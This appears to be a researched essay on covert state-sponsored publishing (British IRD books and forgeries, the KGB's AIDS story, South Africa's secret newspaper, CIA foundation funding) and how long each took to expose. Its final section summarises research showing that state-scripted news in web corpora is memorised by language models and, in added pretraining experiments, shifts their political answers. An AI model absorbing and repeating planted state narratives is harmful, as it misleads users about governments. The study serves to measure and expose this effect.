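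The department's researchers collected material from communist newspapers, foreign broadcasts, academic studies and intelligence reports. Its editors turned this into briefings, articles and books, which embassy staff passed to journalists, lecturers, politicians and trade union leaders. At home, the department supplied selected MPs and reporters in the same way. Recipients could use the information as their own but had to keep its source secret. Instructions from 1955 told officials who could not evade a question about the source to reply that the government had been asked for the information and had given it.

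These arrangements confused some of the diplomats who carried them out. In 1951 an official at the embassy in Lima called the department's material "black" propaganda. John Peck, who headed the IRD, replied that it was grey at most, because the embassy openly identified itself to the person who received it. A journalist who accepted a briefing therefore knew the source, but the people who later read the journalist's article had no idea that an embassy was involved.

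The IRD sometimes used journalism it had not written. Soviet and Chinese agencies supplied news to papers in developing countries that could afford nothing else, so the IRD arranged with British news organisations to distribute their articles there cheaply or free. *The Observer* acknowledged that its foreign news service had made such an arrangement in 1968, on condition that nobody altered the articles. The British government thus influenced which reporting editors abroad could afford, even when the articles were accurate and independently written.

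The largest publishing project was Background Books, a series of short guides to politics and world affairs that began in 1951 and ran to more than a hundred titles. Bertrand Russell wrote *What Is Communism?*, and other contributors included the trade unionist Victor Feather and the Soviet specialist Leonard Schapiro. Three commercial publishers issued the series in turn. A cover note told readers that the books would not interpret current history for them but would "help you to interpret it for yourself". Igrek found a 1956 leaflet from the Readers' Union, a British book club that promoted the series, that gave production as over 300,000 copies, excluding many foreign-language editions.

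Stephen Watts, who edited Background Books as a freelance, also ran Ampersand, a small company that the IRD financed. Watts told *The Observer* that he discussed possible titles with the heads of the department and then commissioned them. The IRD bought up to several hundred copies of a title for distribution overseas and covered the production costs of books that Ampersand published itself. According to Ampersand's accounts, the department reimbursed it £89,670 between 1967 and 1976, or about £9,000 a year. The accounts also list payments of £55,991 to The Bodley Head, the last publisher of Background Books. The Bodley Head could not confirm the figure, and its managing director said he had known nothing of Ampersand's link with the Foreign Office. The Independent's *The British Ministry of Propaganda* adds that some Ampersand books appeared under the imprint of Allen and Unwin, which was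 also unaware of the link.

The department could also affect what people read by choosing among existing books. Each year it selected 24 anti-communist titles from commercial publishers for translation and distribution, and it often helped foreign publishers obtain the rights. In 1955 the British embassy in Bonn asked for several books for its libraries. Arthur Koestler was a prominent anti-communist and the department supported other works of his, but officials in London recommended against his *Scum of the Earth* because it condemned French leaders for their treatment of political prisoners at the start of the Second World War. They also turned down a collection of essays by exiled writers because it was politically vague.

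Some of the subsidised books contained very little open propaganda. In 1955 the IRD began distributing the Bellman Books, twelve short works by scholars and politicians on subjects such as human rights, education and living standards. The department warned its officers that some of the books criticised the "free world", but thought they might persuade some readers better than direct attacks on communism would. The Colonial Office received a letter recommending the series for educated readers in the colonies, partly because its authors were respected and would not seem to be "talking down". Open disagreement with the West was useful to the IRD for much the same reason it had been useful to the CIA's Congress for Cultural Freedom.

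British readers were among the audience from the start. Christopher Mayhew, the junior minister who proposed the department, wanted it to produce a book praising British social democracy. In a top-secret memo of December 1947, he advised against selling an English edition at home, because critics could attack it for spending taxpayers' money on domestic politics. He suggested sending copies privately to "key people" instead. Within a year the government was secretly subsidising *Freedom First*, an anti-communist publication for trade unionists. Background Books later went well beyond Mayhew's restriction and were on general sale in Britain, with advertisements in *The Spectator* and reviews in academic journals. Buyers could not object that their taxes had already helped pay for the books, because they did not know.

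Officials found it hard to tell whether any of this worked, partly because of the secrecy. In 1955 the embassy in Amman reported that it sent material in plain envelopes and that the effect was "difficult to judge in view of the need to conceal its source". The same embassy believed that pamphlets on communist atheism had made a strong impression on some Muslim religious leaders, and it asked for simpler material on that theme. This was the impression of the people doing the work, and they had no measurements to support it. Another official, P. F. Grey, wrote that year that the British public had become noticeably more realistic about communism and gave much of the credit to well-informed commentators. But the Soviet Union's actions in Eastern Europe would have made many people more critical even without the Foreign Office's work.

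### Soviet money and the story about AIDS

Soviet covert publishing is harder to document than British, because most of the KGB's files remain closed. Much of the evidence comes from defectors, who knew the operations from the inside but depended on their new hosts and had reasons to make their former work sound important. The Soviets called such work "active measures", a term that covered both open and secret ways of influencing foreign countries. *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the KGB preferred to place false stories in non-Soviet media. The KGB used communist papers abroad when it had to, but made great efforts to reach mainstream ones. Nominally independent bodies such as the World Peace Council and the International Organisation of Journalists also supported Soviet policies.

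*Formative Battles* (Ward, Pierson and Beyer, 2019) mentions newspapers abroad that the Soviet Union financed and used to spread anti-American stories. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain in 1992, brought out notes on the agency's files, which the historian Christopher Andrew later turned into two books. According to the notes, the KGB had ten Indian newspapers on its payroll in 1973 and claimed to have planted 3,789 articles in the Indian press during 1972. KGB officers compiled these figures to report their own success, so the figures could well be too high. The evidence is firmer for one French case. In 1980 a court convicted the journalist Pierre-Charles Pathé, who had used KGB money to publish *Synthesis*, a newsletter for politicians and other journalists.

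The best-known Soviet operation began in July 1983 with a front-page story in *Patriot*, a small Indian newspaper. In the headline, the paper claimed that AIDS might invade India and that American experiments had caused the disease. The article relied on a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist", who claimed that the US Department of Defense had created AIDS as a biological weapon. The writer added that the experiments had got out of control and that the United States planned to move them to developing countries with compliant governments.

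The letter actually came from Service A, the KGB department for active measures, according to *What's Old Is New Again*, a history of the campaign. After the Soviet collapse, Yevgeny Primakov, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, admitted that Service A had fabricated the AIDS story. Recently opened Eastern Bloc files confirm this, so the evidence for the campaign's origin does not come only from defectors. The claim that the KGB set up *Patriot* is less certain because it comes from a defector, Ilya Dzhirkvelov.

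The story got little attention for some time, until the Soviet press reported it as fact without mentioning that the source was an anonymous letter. *What's Old Is New Again* puts the delay at eighteen months, but *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, the weekly usually credited with reviving the story, published its article in October 1985, more than two years after *Patriot* published the story. A CIA assessment of a different operation described this as the usual Soviet procedure, in which officers planted a story abroad and the Soviet press repeated it, making both the original and the later versions seem more credible.

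The next version of the story came from Jacob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Germany. He wrote a 52-page booklet arguing that military scientists had made the AIDS virus by joining two natural ones, visna and HTLV-1. He claimed that they made it at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and tested it on prisoners, who carried it to New York after their release. According to *What's Old Is New Again*, Service A recruited Segal to give the story scientific support, but that does not settle whether he believed the theory. Newspapers could now cite a named professor with a technical explanation instead of an unsigned letter.

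Segal's booklet spread widely in mid-1986, particularly in Africa, where letters to newspapers offered similar "proof". In October the *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, put the story on its front page, and an international news agency repeated it. The paper was conservative, so its readers would hardly have suspected a Soviet origin. By 1987 major media in 80 countries had covered the story in 30 languages, though these figures don't show how many people believed it.

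The claim was false, but it drew on facts that readers could check. The United States had run a biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick until President Nixon ended it. In a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, which became public in 1972, government doctors had deceived black men with syphilis and left them untreated. Ladislav Bittman, who defected after working on disinformation for Czechoslovakia, explained that he looked for existing divisions and tried to widen them, and never invented a big lie from nothing. Laszlo Szabo, a Hungarian defector, remembered his superior telling him in 1965 that truth did not matter if the idea was good, because specialists would make it look truthful and "get it published in some little paper somewhere". The AIDS campaign fits both men's accounts, though neither worked on it.

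Many people still believed some form of the story long after Moscow had disowned it. Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn surveyed 500 African Americans by telephone and published the results in 2005. Nearly half agreed that HIV was man-made, about 27% that a government laboratory had produced AIDS, and 12% that the CIA had created and spread it. The first figure is a poor measure of belief in the Soviet story, because people can think HIV is man-made without blaming the Pentagon or the CIA.

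Even the narrower figures cannot isolate the effect of the KGB's campaign. The Tuskegee study had given black Americans a strong reason to suspect government doctors before anyone had heard of AIDS, and some would probably have suspected them over AIDS even if *Patriot* had never printed the letter. The survey, taken nearly two decades later, does suggest that the belief could survive without continuing Soviet promotion.

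### South Africa's secret newspaper

In the 1970s South Africa's white minority government also used private owners to hide its role, but it went further and started a daily newspaper. The Department of Information, under the minister Connie Mulder and its chief official, Eschel Rhoodie, ran more than a hundred secret projects to improve the country's reputation abroad and help the government at home. Much of the money came through the defence budget, where Parliament could not easily see it. The main evidence comes from the Erasmus Commission, a judicial inquiry that examined the projects in 1978 and 1979 after journalists uncovered some of them.

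The most expensive project was *The Citizen*, an English-language daily launched in September 1976. The leading English-language papers criticised the government, and *The Citizen* gave their readers a sympathetic alternative. Its public owner was Louis Luyt, a wealthy fertiliser manufacturer who could plausibly have paid for it, but the state had supplied some 32 million rand. The department also subsidised *To the Point*, a weekly news magazine that circulated at home and abroad, and secretly funded feature films, including some for black South African audiences. The commission found that the department had financed John McGoff, an American publisher who tried unsuccessfully to buy the *Washington Star*, but McGoff denied this.

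The inquiry established the payments more reliably than who approved them. It initially cleared John Vorster, who had been prime minister at the time, then reversed itself in 1979 and concluded that he had known about the arrangements. Its records also contain little about whether the publishing influenced readers. *The Citizen* let the government put its views across every day on any subject, which no single book could do, but the newspaper needed so much public money that it may not have been winning over its intended readers.

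### Real intermediaries and invented ones

All three states relied on people and businesses that existed independently of them. Luyt had real wealth, The Bodley Head was a real commercial publisher, and Conan Doyle had readers who trusted him long before Masterman invited him to a meeting. Not all of these intermediaries knew what they were part of. Luyt knew, Max Reinhardt of The Bodley Head said he did not, and the editors who reprinted the AIDS story probably thought it was real news. Intermediaries who did not know were useful to the sponsor because they could not give the secret away.

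Other operations relied on forgery, a form of black propaganda. The Soviet Union is better known for this, but the IRD did it too. Cormac's *UK "Black" Productions* uses files declassified in 2019 and 2020 to identify around 350 operations between 1951 and 1975 in which the department issued forgeries or wrote in the name of groups that did not exist. One invented group was called the Loyal African Brothers. Former officials had long denied that the IRD used such methods. The work was slow because officers had to match letterheads, signatures, envelopes and staples.

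Most of the factual claims in these British forgeries were broadly accurate, though selective, so checking each one would have missed most of the deception. Cormac argues that the false source did more than get true information to suspicious readers. A warning about Moscow has a different effect when it seems to come from an African liberation movement or a religious organisation, which can write more angrily than a British embassy could. Some of the material encouraged violence or religious hatred.

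*What's Old Is New Again* warns against treating Soviet and Western disinformation as equivalent. It notes that the Soviet effort was much larger and generally aimed to destabilise American society. It also finds no evidence of an American campaign as dangerous to public health as the AIDS story. Cormac agrees that the British programme was small compared with the Soviet one. The difference in methods is less clear. The United States also spread stories against its rival, including one about booby-trapped Soviet toys in Afghanistan, as Ward and colleagues note. Scale and harm therefore distinguish these campaigns better than whether a country used forgery or subsidies.

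Forgeries were meant to work quickly, and they could fail quickly too. Before the 1984 Olympic Games in Los Angeles, the KGB sent letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan to the Olympic committees of 20 African and Asian countries, threatening to kill their athletes. None of the threatened athletes withdrew. American analysts noticed grammatical errors typical of Slavic speakers and a hyphen in the Klan's name that the Klan did not use. Subsidised books could stay in libraries for decades, and the IRD was prepared to wait for results. In *Lessons from the Cold War's disinformation front*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, recounts that the IRD propagandist John Rayner insisted that a lack of visible reactions did not prove a campaign had failed. Rayner had a point, but the same argument could have justified funding almost any campaign,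 including ones that had no effect.

The two methods also leave different evidence. A forged letter names a false author, so an expert may be able to expose it from the wording or the paper. But Bertrand Russell did write *What Is Communism?*, so examining his prose would not have revealed that the Foreign Office was supporting the series. That information was in Ampersand's accounts and the department's files.

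## How the campaigns were exposed, and how long it took

Financial records also exposed the CIA's cultural funding, and many of them were open to the public years before a journalist read them. In late 1957 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began requiring tax-exempt foundations to file a detailed form. It had a confidential part listing every gift a foundation received, and a part available to the public on request listing every grant it made. As Warner explains in the CIA's history of the programme, the instructions were confusing, so accountants often attached both lists to the public part, and IRS clerks filed them that way. A reader could then see that a foundation had received money from an obscure trust and given money to a student organisation or a magazine.

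By the summer of 1958, the three CIA offices responsible for the funding network had all seen signs of danger. In 1961, according to a chapter of the history released by the National Archives, a State Department official feared a "cultural U-2 incident", a reference to the American spy plane the Soviet Union had shot down the year before. From 1962, the agency's chief lawyer pressed for changes, but the officers who managed the money thought he was exaggerating.

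### From Patman's hearing to *Ramparts*

Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, was investigating the financial practices of tax-free foundations, not propaganda, when he became interested in the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a genuine New York charity, in August 1964. Tax officials told him in confidence that the fund passed on money for the CIA. He asked the agency for a briefing, and an officer visited him and promised further details but never sent them. On 31 August Patman lost patience and announced at a public hearing that the CIA had used the fund as a conduit. He also named eight other foundations, which had together given the fund almost $1 million, according to a press report in the CIA's files. CounterPunch's *Fragments of Sol Chaneles Lost Manuscript on CIA Book Publishing Operations* (2020) lists the Gotham Foundation, the Price Fund and the Edsel Fund among them.

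The CIA and senior tax officials quickly persuaded Patman to say no more, and he told reporters he was dropping the matter "so far as the CIA is concerned". The IRS then restricted access to the files of the Kaplan Fund and the eight foundations. When the scandal broke in 1967, Time's *Pandora's Cashbox* called the outcry belated, since Congress had heard about the method two and a half years earlier.

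There were two investigations of the money in 1966, although CounterPunch writes that nobody made a real effort to trace it before *Ramparts*, a little-known political magazine, did so in 1967. The *New York Times* assigned several reporters to the subject in late 1965 and published five articles the following April. In one of them, it named the Congress for Cultural Freedom, the CIA-backed association of writers and scholars, and wrote that the association's magazine *Encounter* had long been "one of the indirect beneficiaries" of CIA funds. Lasky and Kristol (1966) replied in a letter, *Freedom of Encounter Magazine*, that the Congress had covered the magazine's small deficit until two years earlier, and they cited published directories that named officers and described activities. The *Times* did not withdraw its statement, as O'Brien noted in New Left Review, but said it had not meant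 to question anyone's independence.

In May 1966 Robert Sherrill published an article in *The Nation* about the American Friends of the Middle East, another CIA client. He relied on a research group that leaders of the car workers' union had sponsored to monitor right-wing foundations. Like Patman, the group found the CIA's money while investigating something else.

Reporters at *Ramparts* started from Patman's list of eight foundations and learned that four had given money to two Boston charities that shared an address, the Independence Foundation and the J. Frederick Brown Foundation. Both charities had made grants to the American Friends of the Middle East and to the National Student Association, the main federation of American student governments. The reporters then looked at the association's other donors. In 1964 the Rabb Foundation had given it $6,000 to pay off a debt, and in the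 same year Rabb had received $6,000 from the Price Fund, one of Patman's eight. Rabb had also received $15,000 from the Independence Foundation and soon passed the same sum to the Farfield Foundation, the public patron of the Congress for Cultural Freedom. These matching sums linked the student association's funding to that of the Congress, which backed *Encounter*.

A study the CIA commissioned in 1966 had privately reached the same conclusion. The agency's grants were easy to spot because they were unusually large and most went to the small field of international activities. The study warned that "every grant led to every other". Warner thinks the problem was built into the method, because publicly visible donors left public records.

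*Ramparts* also had an insider, Michael Wood, the student association's fundraiser. In March 1966 Wood was threatening to resign because he could not understand the secrecy around the organisation's money, so its president, Philip Sherburne, told him about the CIA. Wood later lost his job and gave the magazine a 50-page memorandum. *Ramparts* presented his disclosure as an attempt to make the association break with the agency, while Warner suspects he wanted revenge. Wood's account and the tax records supported each other. Meanwhile the CIA, working with the FBI, compiled reports on the magazine's staff to find out whether foreigners were behind it.

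On 13 February 1967 a *New York Times* reporter telephoned Eugene Groves, the association's new president, and read him an advertisement that *Ramparts* had booked for the next day's paper. Groves decided to admit the relationship before the magazine could reveal it. The State Department confirmed it on 14 February, about 15 years after the payments began.

After this confirmation, other journalists could treat a grant from one of the suspect foundations as strong evidence rather than just a clue. Burke's *How Patman Expose Died* listed grants from one of these foundations, the Independence Foundation, including $256,483 for the student association, $145,000 for a research fund in New York and $101,000 for a marketing institute in Boston. Ramparts (1967) joked that reporters were trading copies of foundation tax returns like bubble gum cards. According to the epilogue of the CIA history,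 reporters exposed dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations in less than a week.

Until 20 May 1967, *Encounter*'s defenders could still say that its editors had been independent. That day, the *Saturday Evening Post* published *I'm Glad the CIA is 'Immoral'* by Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division in charge of these projects (reprinted in the Post's *Why Americans Don't Trust the CIA*, 2016). Braden meant to defend the agency, but Spartacus Educational's *Thomas Braden* recounts that he confirmed it had subsidised *Encounter* for more than ten years and had an agent on the magazine's staff.

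### What the official inquiries added

President Lyndon Johnson responded to the student scandal by appointing a three-member committee led by Nicholas Katzenbach of the State Department. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, was also a member. The committee worked for only 43 days and could examine only the CIA's relations with American educational and voluntary organisations. According to the US Senate report of 1976, Katzenbach later testified that Johnson had appointed the committee partly to prevent a full investigation by Congress.

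The committee recommended that no federal agency should secretly fund such organisations, and Johnson accepted this in March 1967. But the ban did not cover companies or foreign institutions. In May the head of the CIA's clandestine operations told officers abroad that secret relations with American businesses were "not, repeat, not barred". Before the deadline, the agency gave some of its clients enough money to last up to two years. It also kept funding a press institute with correspondents around the world, a foreign news feature service and a foreign research and publishing institute. The Senate investigators thought many of the new restrictions were meant to prevent further disclosures.

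The first official account was also incomplete. The day after the State Department's confirmation, Helms told a closed congressional hearing that the CIA had only given the students money and had not tried to guide how they spent it or ran their organisation. But the Senate investigators, who had access to most of the earlier files, found that the CIA had used the association's summer seminars to pick out future leaders and promote their candidacies. It had also paid for more than 250 American students to attend international youth festivals, and used them for tasks such as reporting on foreigners they met.

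### Exposure of the other campaigns

Sir Gilbert Parker, who ran Wellington House's American mailing list during the First World War, described his propaganda work in *Harper's Magazine* in March 1918. By then the United States was fighting on Britain's side, so the disclosure could do little harm. The rest came out in 1935, too late for wartime readers to take it into account.

Britain's Information Research Department operated for almost thirty years without being publicly exposed. *The Observer* described its publishing in 1978, the year after the department closed, working partly from the accounts of Ampersand, a small company the department had financed. The department's forgeries stayed largely hidden until the government released more files in 2019 and 2020, perhaps because forged letters, unlike the subsidies, left no publisher's accounts to follow.

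The South African government's secret funding of the newspaper *The Citizen* became public after only about two years. Journalists had already uncovered some of the Department of Information's projects when Anton Mostert, a judge investigating breaches of currency rules, released evidence about the paper in November 1978. The Erasmus Commission then established where the money had come from. The scheme was difficult to conceal for long because it required so much money and so many people to handle it.

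The US government exposed the Soviet story that the United States had created AIDS. In 1981 the Reagan administration had set up the Active Measures Working Group, about 20 officials from several departments who identified and publicised Soviet deception. The CIA's foreign media service monitored *Patriot*, the Indian newspaper where the story first appeared, and later saw the Soviet press repeat the story. The working group published a report in spring 1987 that blamed Moscow. According to *What's Old Is New Again*, Mikhail Gorbachev angrily produced this report at a meeting with the US secretary of state that October.

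The United States also threatened to end joint AIDS research, which Soviet scientists needed, and Moscow soon disowned the story. One American official compared the effect to turning off a tap. The report, the threat and Gorbachev's wish for better relations came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much publicity achieved by itself. Primakov acknowledged the campaign on behalf of Russian intelligence in 1992.

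The Russian edition of *Doctor Zhivago* took the longest to expose. Rumours about the CIA's role circulated for years, but the agency did not release its files until 2014.

| Campaign | Began | First credible exposure | Official confirmation | Years to exposure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington House's secret use of authors | 1914 | 1935 (American mailings partly disclosed in 1918) | Official records, in use by historians by 1975 | 21 | Later research |
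| Information Research Department: subsidised books | 1948 | 1978 | Release of the department's files | 30 | Journalists and company accounts |
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | 1950 | 1966 | 1967 for the wider network; by 1995 for the Congress by name | 16 | A congressional inquiry, tax records and insiders |
| Information Research Department: forgeries | 1951 | 2019 | 2019–2020 | 68 | Archives |
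| CIA edition of *Doctor Zhivago* | 1958 | 2014 | 2014 | 56 | Archives |
| *The Citizen* | 1976 | 1978 | 1979 | 2 | Journalists, a judge and a commission |
| Soviet AIDS story | 1983 | 1987 | 1992 | 4 | A rival government's monitoring of the press |

In the table, an exposure means an account with evidence that an outsider could reasonably accept, and some of the dates depend on this definition. For example, communists had routinely called the Congress for Cultural Freedom a pawn of Washington. They were right about its sponsor, but they offered no records to prove it and had an obvious motive to say it, so their accusations don't count as an exposure.

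### What readers could tell from the text

No one identified the sponsor in any of these seven cases just by reading a book or article closely. O'Brien came closest in his 1963 review, where he noticed how gently *Encounter* treated America's allies. But editors who sincerely agreed with Washington could have produced the same magazine without government money, so it took tax records and former officials to show who had paid.

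Members of the radical group Students for a Democratic Society studied the National Student Association's annual reports and publicly concluded that it must be receiving secret government money. They based this conclusion on information about its finances, which its political statements would not have given them.

The AIDS story is a partial exception. American analysts detected it from public newspapers and broadcasts, without a defector or a bank statement. But they compared coverage from different countries over several years, and they already knew the pattern from other Soviet operations. One article in *Patriot* would not have been enough. Even with the whole sequence, Soviet editors could have found a genuine Indian article and repeated it because it suited them. The press evidence showed that Moscow was promoting the story, but proof that the KGB had invented it came only after the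 Soviet collapse.

Forgeries are easier to catch from their wording, as the KGB's fake Ku Klux Klan letters showed. Even in that case, American intelligence also seems to have had human sources inside the Soviet services.

### Why the average delay is probably too short

The seven delays in the table range from 2 to 68 years, with an average of 28. The average covers only campaigns that have been discovered. At the end of 2000, the same table would have had five cases and an average of about 15 years. The two campaigns discovered since then had both begun in the 1950s, and adding them nearly doubled the average. Today's table also leaves out any campaign that is still secret, and whose delay is therefore still growing.

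Nobody can correct the average properly without knowing how many campaigns remain hidden. The hidden campaigns may also differ from the known ones. The CIA's foundations had to support large organisations year after year, which gave investigators hundreds of transactions to compare. A single payment to a novelist would have left much less evidence. The short delays for *The Citizen* and the AIDS story don't show that exposure became faster, because other campaigns from the 1980s might still be hidden.

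Kathleen Bailey, who led the Active Measures Working Group for a time, recalled that the group often knew a false story came from Moscow but could not prove it well enough to say so publicly. To study the CIA's work with journalists, the Senate investigators chose just over 20 cases from summaries, and the agency screened the documents and removed the names. The investigators called their conclusions tentative and said they were far from having the full picture.

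Some delays in the table may be too long, because an accurate exposure in a local newspaper, or in a language that few historians of propaganda read, could have gone unnoticed. This error is smaller than the one caused by campaigns missing from the table altogether, and would not offset it.

### What happened to the books and articles

Exposure seldom changed the publications themselves. There is no sign that libraries or publishers systematically labelled or withdrew the CIA's books. This would have been difficult, because the Senate report identified only a handful of titles and librarians had no complete list to work from.

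Publishers also had reasons to leave the books alone. Many authors had written what they believed, so a publisher could defend the text as genuine. The scandal also ruined few reputations, and Warner concludes in the CIA history that no prominent figure in the Congress for Cultural Freedom suffered much real harm. *Encounter* already had a new backer, the British newspaper group that owned the *Mirror*, and continued to appear for more than twenty years.

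Disowning or exposing a campaign did not remove or correct the material already in print. When Moscow disowned the AIDS story, articles repeating it were already in newspaper archives around the world, and they stayed there uncorrected. The Background Books and CIA-backed translations already on library shelves still did not name their sponsors after the later disclosures.

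## State media in training data and its effect on chatbots

A subsidised book can influence only the people who read it, whereas text on the open web can also enter a language model's training data. Researchers have begun to measure how much state text this data contains and to test whether it changes a model's answers. The most detailed work so far, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), reports five studies of China and a sixth of 37 other countries. Waight, Yang and colleagues chose China partly because it has a huge web and little press freedom, and partly because they could trace particular newspaper articles back to government scripts.

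### Scripted news in a Chinese web corpus

The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a state has scripted or curated, whether or not it carries a label. They had two collections of it. The first, which some of them had identified earlier, held 530,694 articles in Chinese newspapers from 2012 to 2022 that appeared to follow a script from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both commercial and party papers printed these articles, so readers may have had no sign of who wrote them. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping and shows users approved articles from official sources.

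The team looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million Chinese documents. Software compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and gave the pair a similarity score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.2 or higher counted as a match. Copied text can score this low because a web page often combines an article with advertisements and other articles, which dilute the overlap. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

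About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned leaders or political institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For pages about football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most of the 3.1 million matched pages shared only some passages with the state articles and were not full reprints. Waight and colleagues think the most common cause of the matches is that standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. Crawlers also copied newspapers that had to carry the scripts, but this was probably less common.

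Only about 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents. The researchers may have missed some official sites, but the ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. A developer who removed every government and news site on the researchers' list would still have kept most of the matched pages.

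The paper found about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts official wording found anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages hosted on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13% of the corpus matched, so the state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common. Developers can also add a separate copy of Wikipedia, as the Olmo 3 team did.

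### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training corpora in this way, so the second study relied on memorization, a model's ability to reproduce training text nearly word for word. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. They counted a phrase as memorized if fewer than 40% of the characters had to be changed to turn the model's continuation into the real one.

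The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates. To test whether the official phrases were easier to guess, the team checked how each phrase continued in a sample of about 9.5 million web documents. They found that 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one ending, compared with 6% of the official ones. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, and memorization is the better explanation.

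This test cannot show which page a model learned a phrase from. One memorized phrase, a slogan about taking Xi's thought as a guide and strengthening the "four consciousnesses", could appear in a party newspaper, on a university's website or in an essay mocking it. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles. The models reproduced some of these too, so at least some longer stretches of scripted news were probably in the training data.

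### Extra training on state news

A model that can reproduce a government's slogans may still give answers critical of that government. The ideal way to test whether state text changes political answers would be to train a large model twice, once with the text and once without it. This would be extremely expensive, so the team instead gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had previously seen very little Chinese.

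The team trained three versions of the model. The first was trained on scripted news, and the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages that shared little wording with state-coordinated media. Each version got up to 64,000 training examples of at most 512 tokens each. All three versions and the original model then went through the same brief post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

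After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. Comparing the three separates the effect of the government's scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese text or more Chinese news.

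When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model replied that it was. After training on all 64,000 scripted examples, it answered that "China is a democratic country". The version trained on unscripted state news denied that China was autocratic but described its system as a hybrid, and the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic. The pattern was less clear in other answers. When asked whether local elections were fair, the original model was already fairly positive, and the version trained on unscripted state news listed several faults.

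The training also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Answers in English also changed, but less.

Some features of the experiment may have made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. The state text came last before post-training, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. Experiments could avoid this by mixing planted text into pretraining from the start. The model had also been trained on so little Chinese that there was little other text to dilute the new examples. When the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank, which suggests that a developer's later training can offset part of it. The main pattern also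 held for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learn from state text in a similar way, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the researchers put 70 such questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers into a single language to hide which was which, and nine research assistants compared each pair. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

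A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with language models judging the answers. For questions about China, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher rate. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The team checked the judges against human ratings and got similar results.

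These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much. An answer with one warmer adjective counts the same as an answer that denies China is an autocracy. They also don't show which answer was more accurate, since the English one could be too harsh.

Many of the test questions were blunt, such as whether a named leader was a dictator, so the researchers used questions from real users for the fifth study. These came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between ChatGPT's underlying models and people who got free access in return for sharing what they wrote. The researchers estimated that about 1.7% of its Chinese conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 people wanted the model to write something, often a school essay or work document, and 29 wanted information or an opinion.

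The team gave the commercial models 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all in both languages. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. WildChat's users are not representative of the public, but the result does not depend on the researchers' own wording.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the Chinese results, other countries with little press freedom should show the same gap. The team chose 37 countries that each have an official language with at least 70% of its speakers living there, so that most text in the language would come from that country. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in that language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

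The less free a country's press, the more answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern also appeared with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. It generally disappeared when the team used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, which makes it less likely that some languages simply lead models to be more polite about every government.

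The result is a correlation among a few countries. Only six were in the index's worst category: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. Language is also an imperfect stand-in for a country's media. Afrikaans represented South Africa, for example, although most South Africans have a different first language. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages.

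### Other explanations

People who write in Chinese may sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model would learn that difference even without state-scripted text. The Llama experiment is the best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But the experiment used a small model with little previous exposure to Chinese.

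Censorship could produce the same gap by removing criticism from the web. The remaining text would then favour the government even if ordinary citizens had written all of it. Counting state-written articles would not detect this form of state influence. Post-training might also contribute, if developers have taught their models to discuss governments more critically in English than in other languages.

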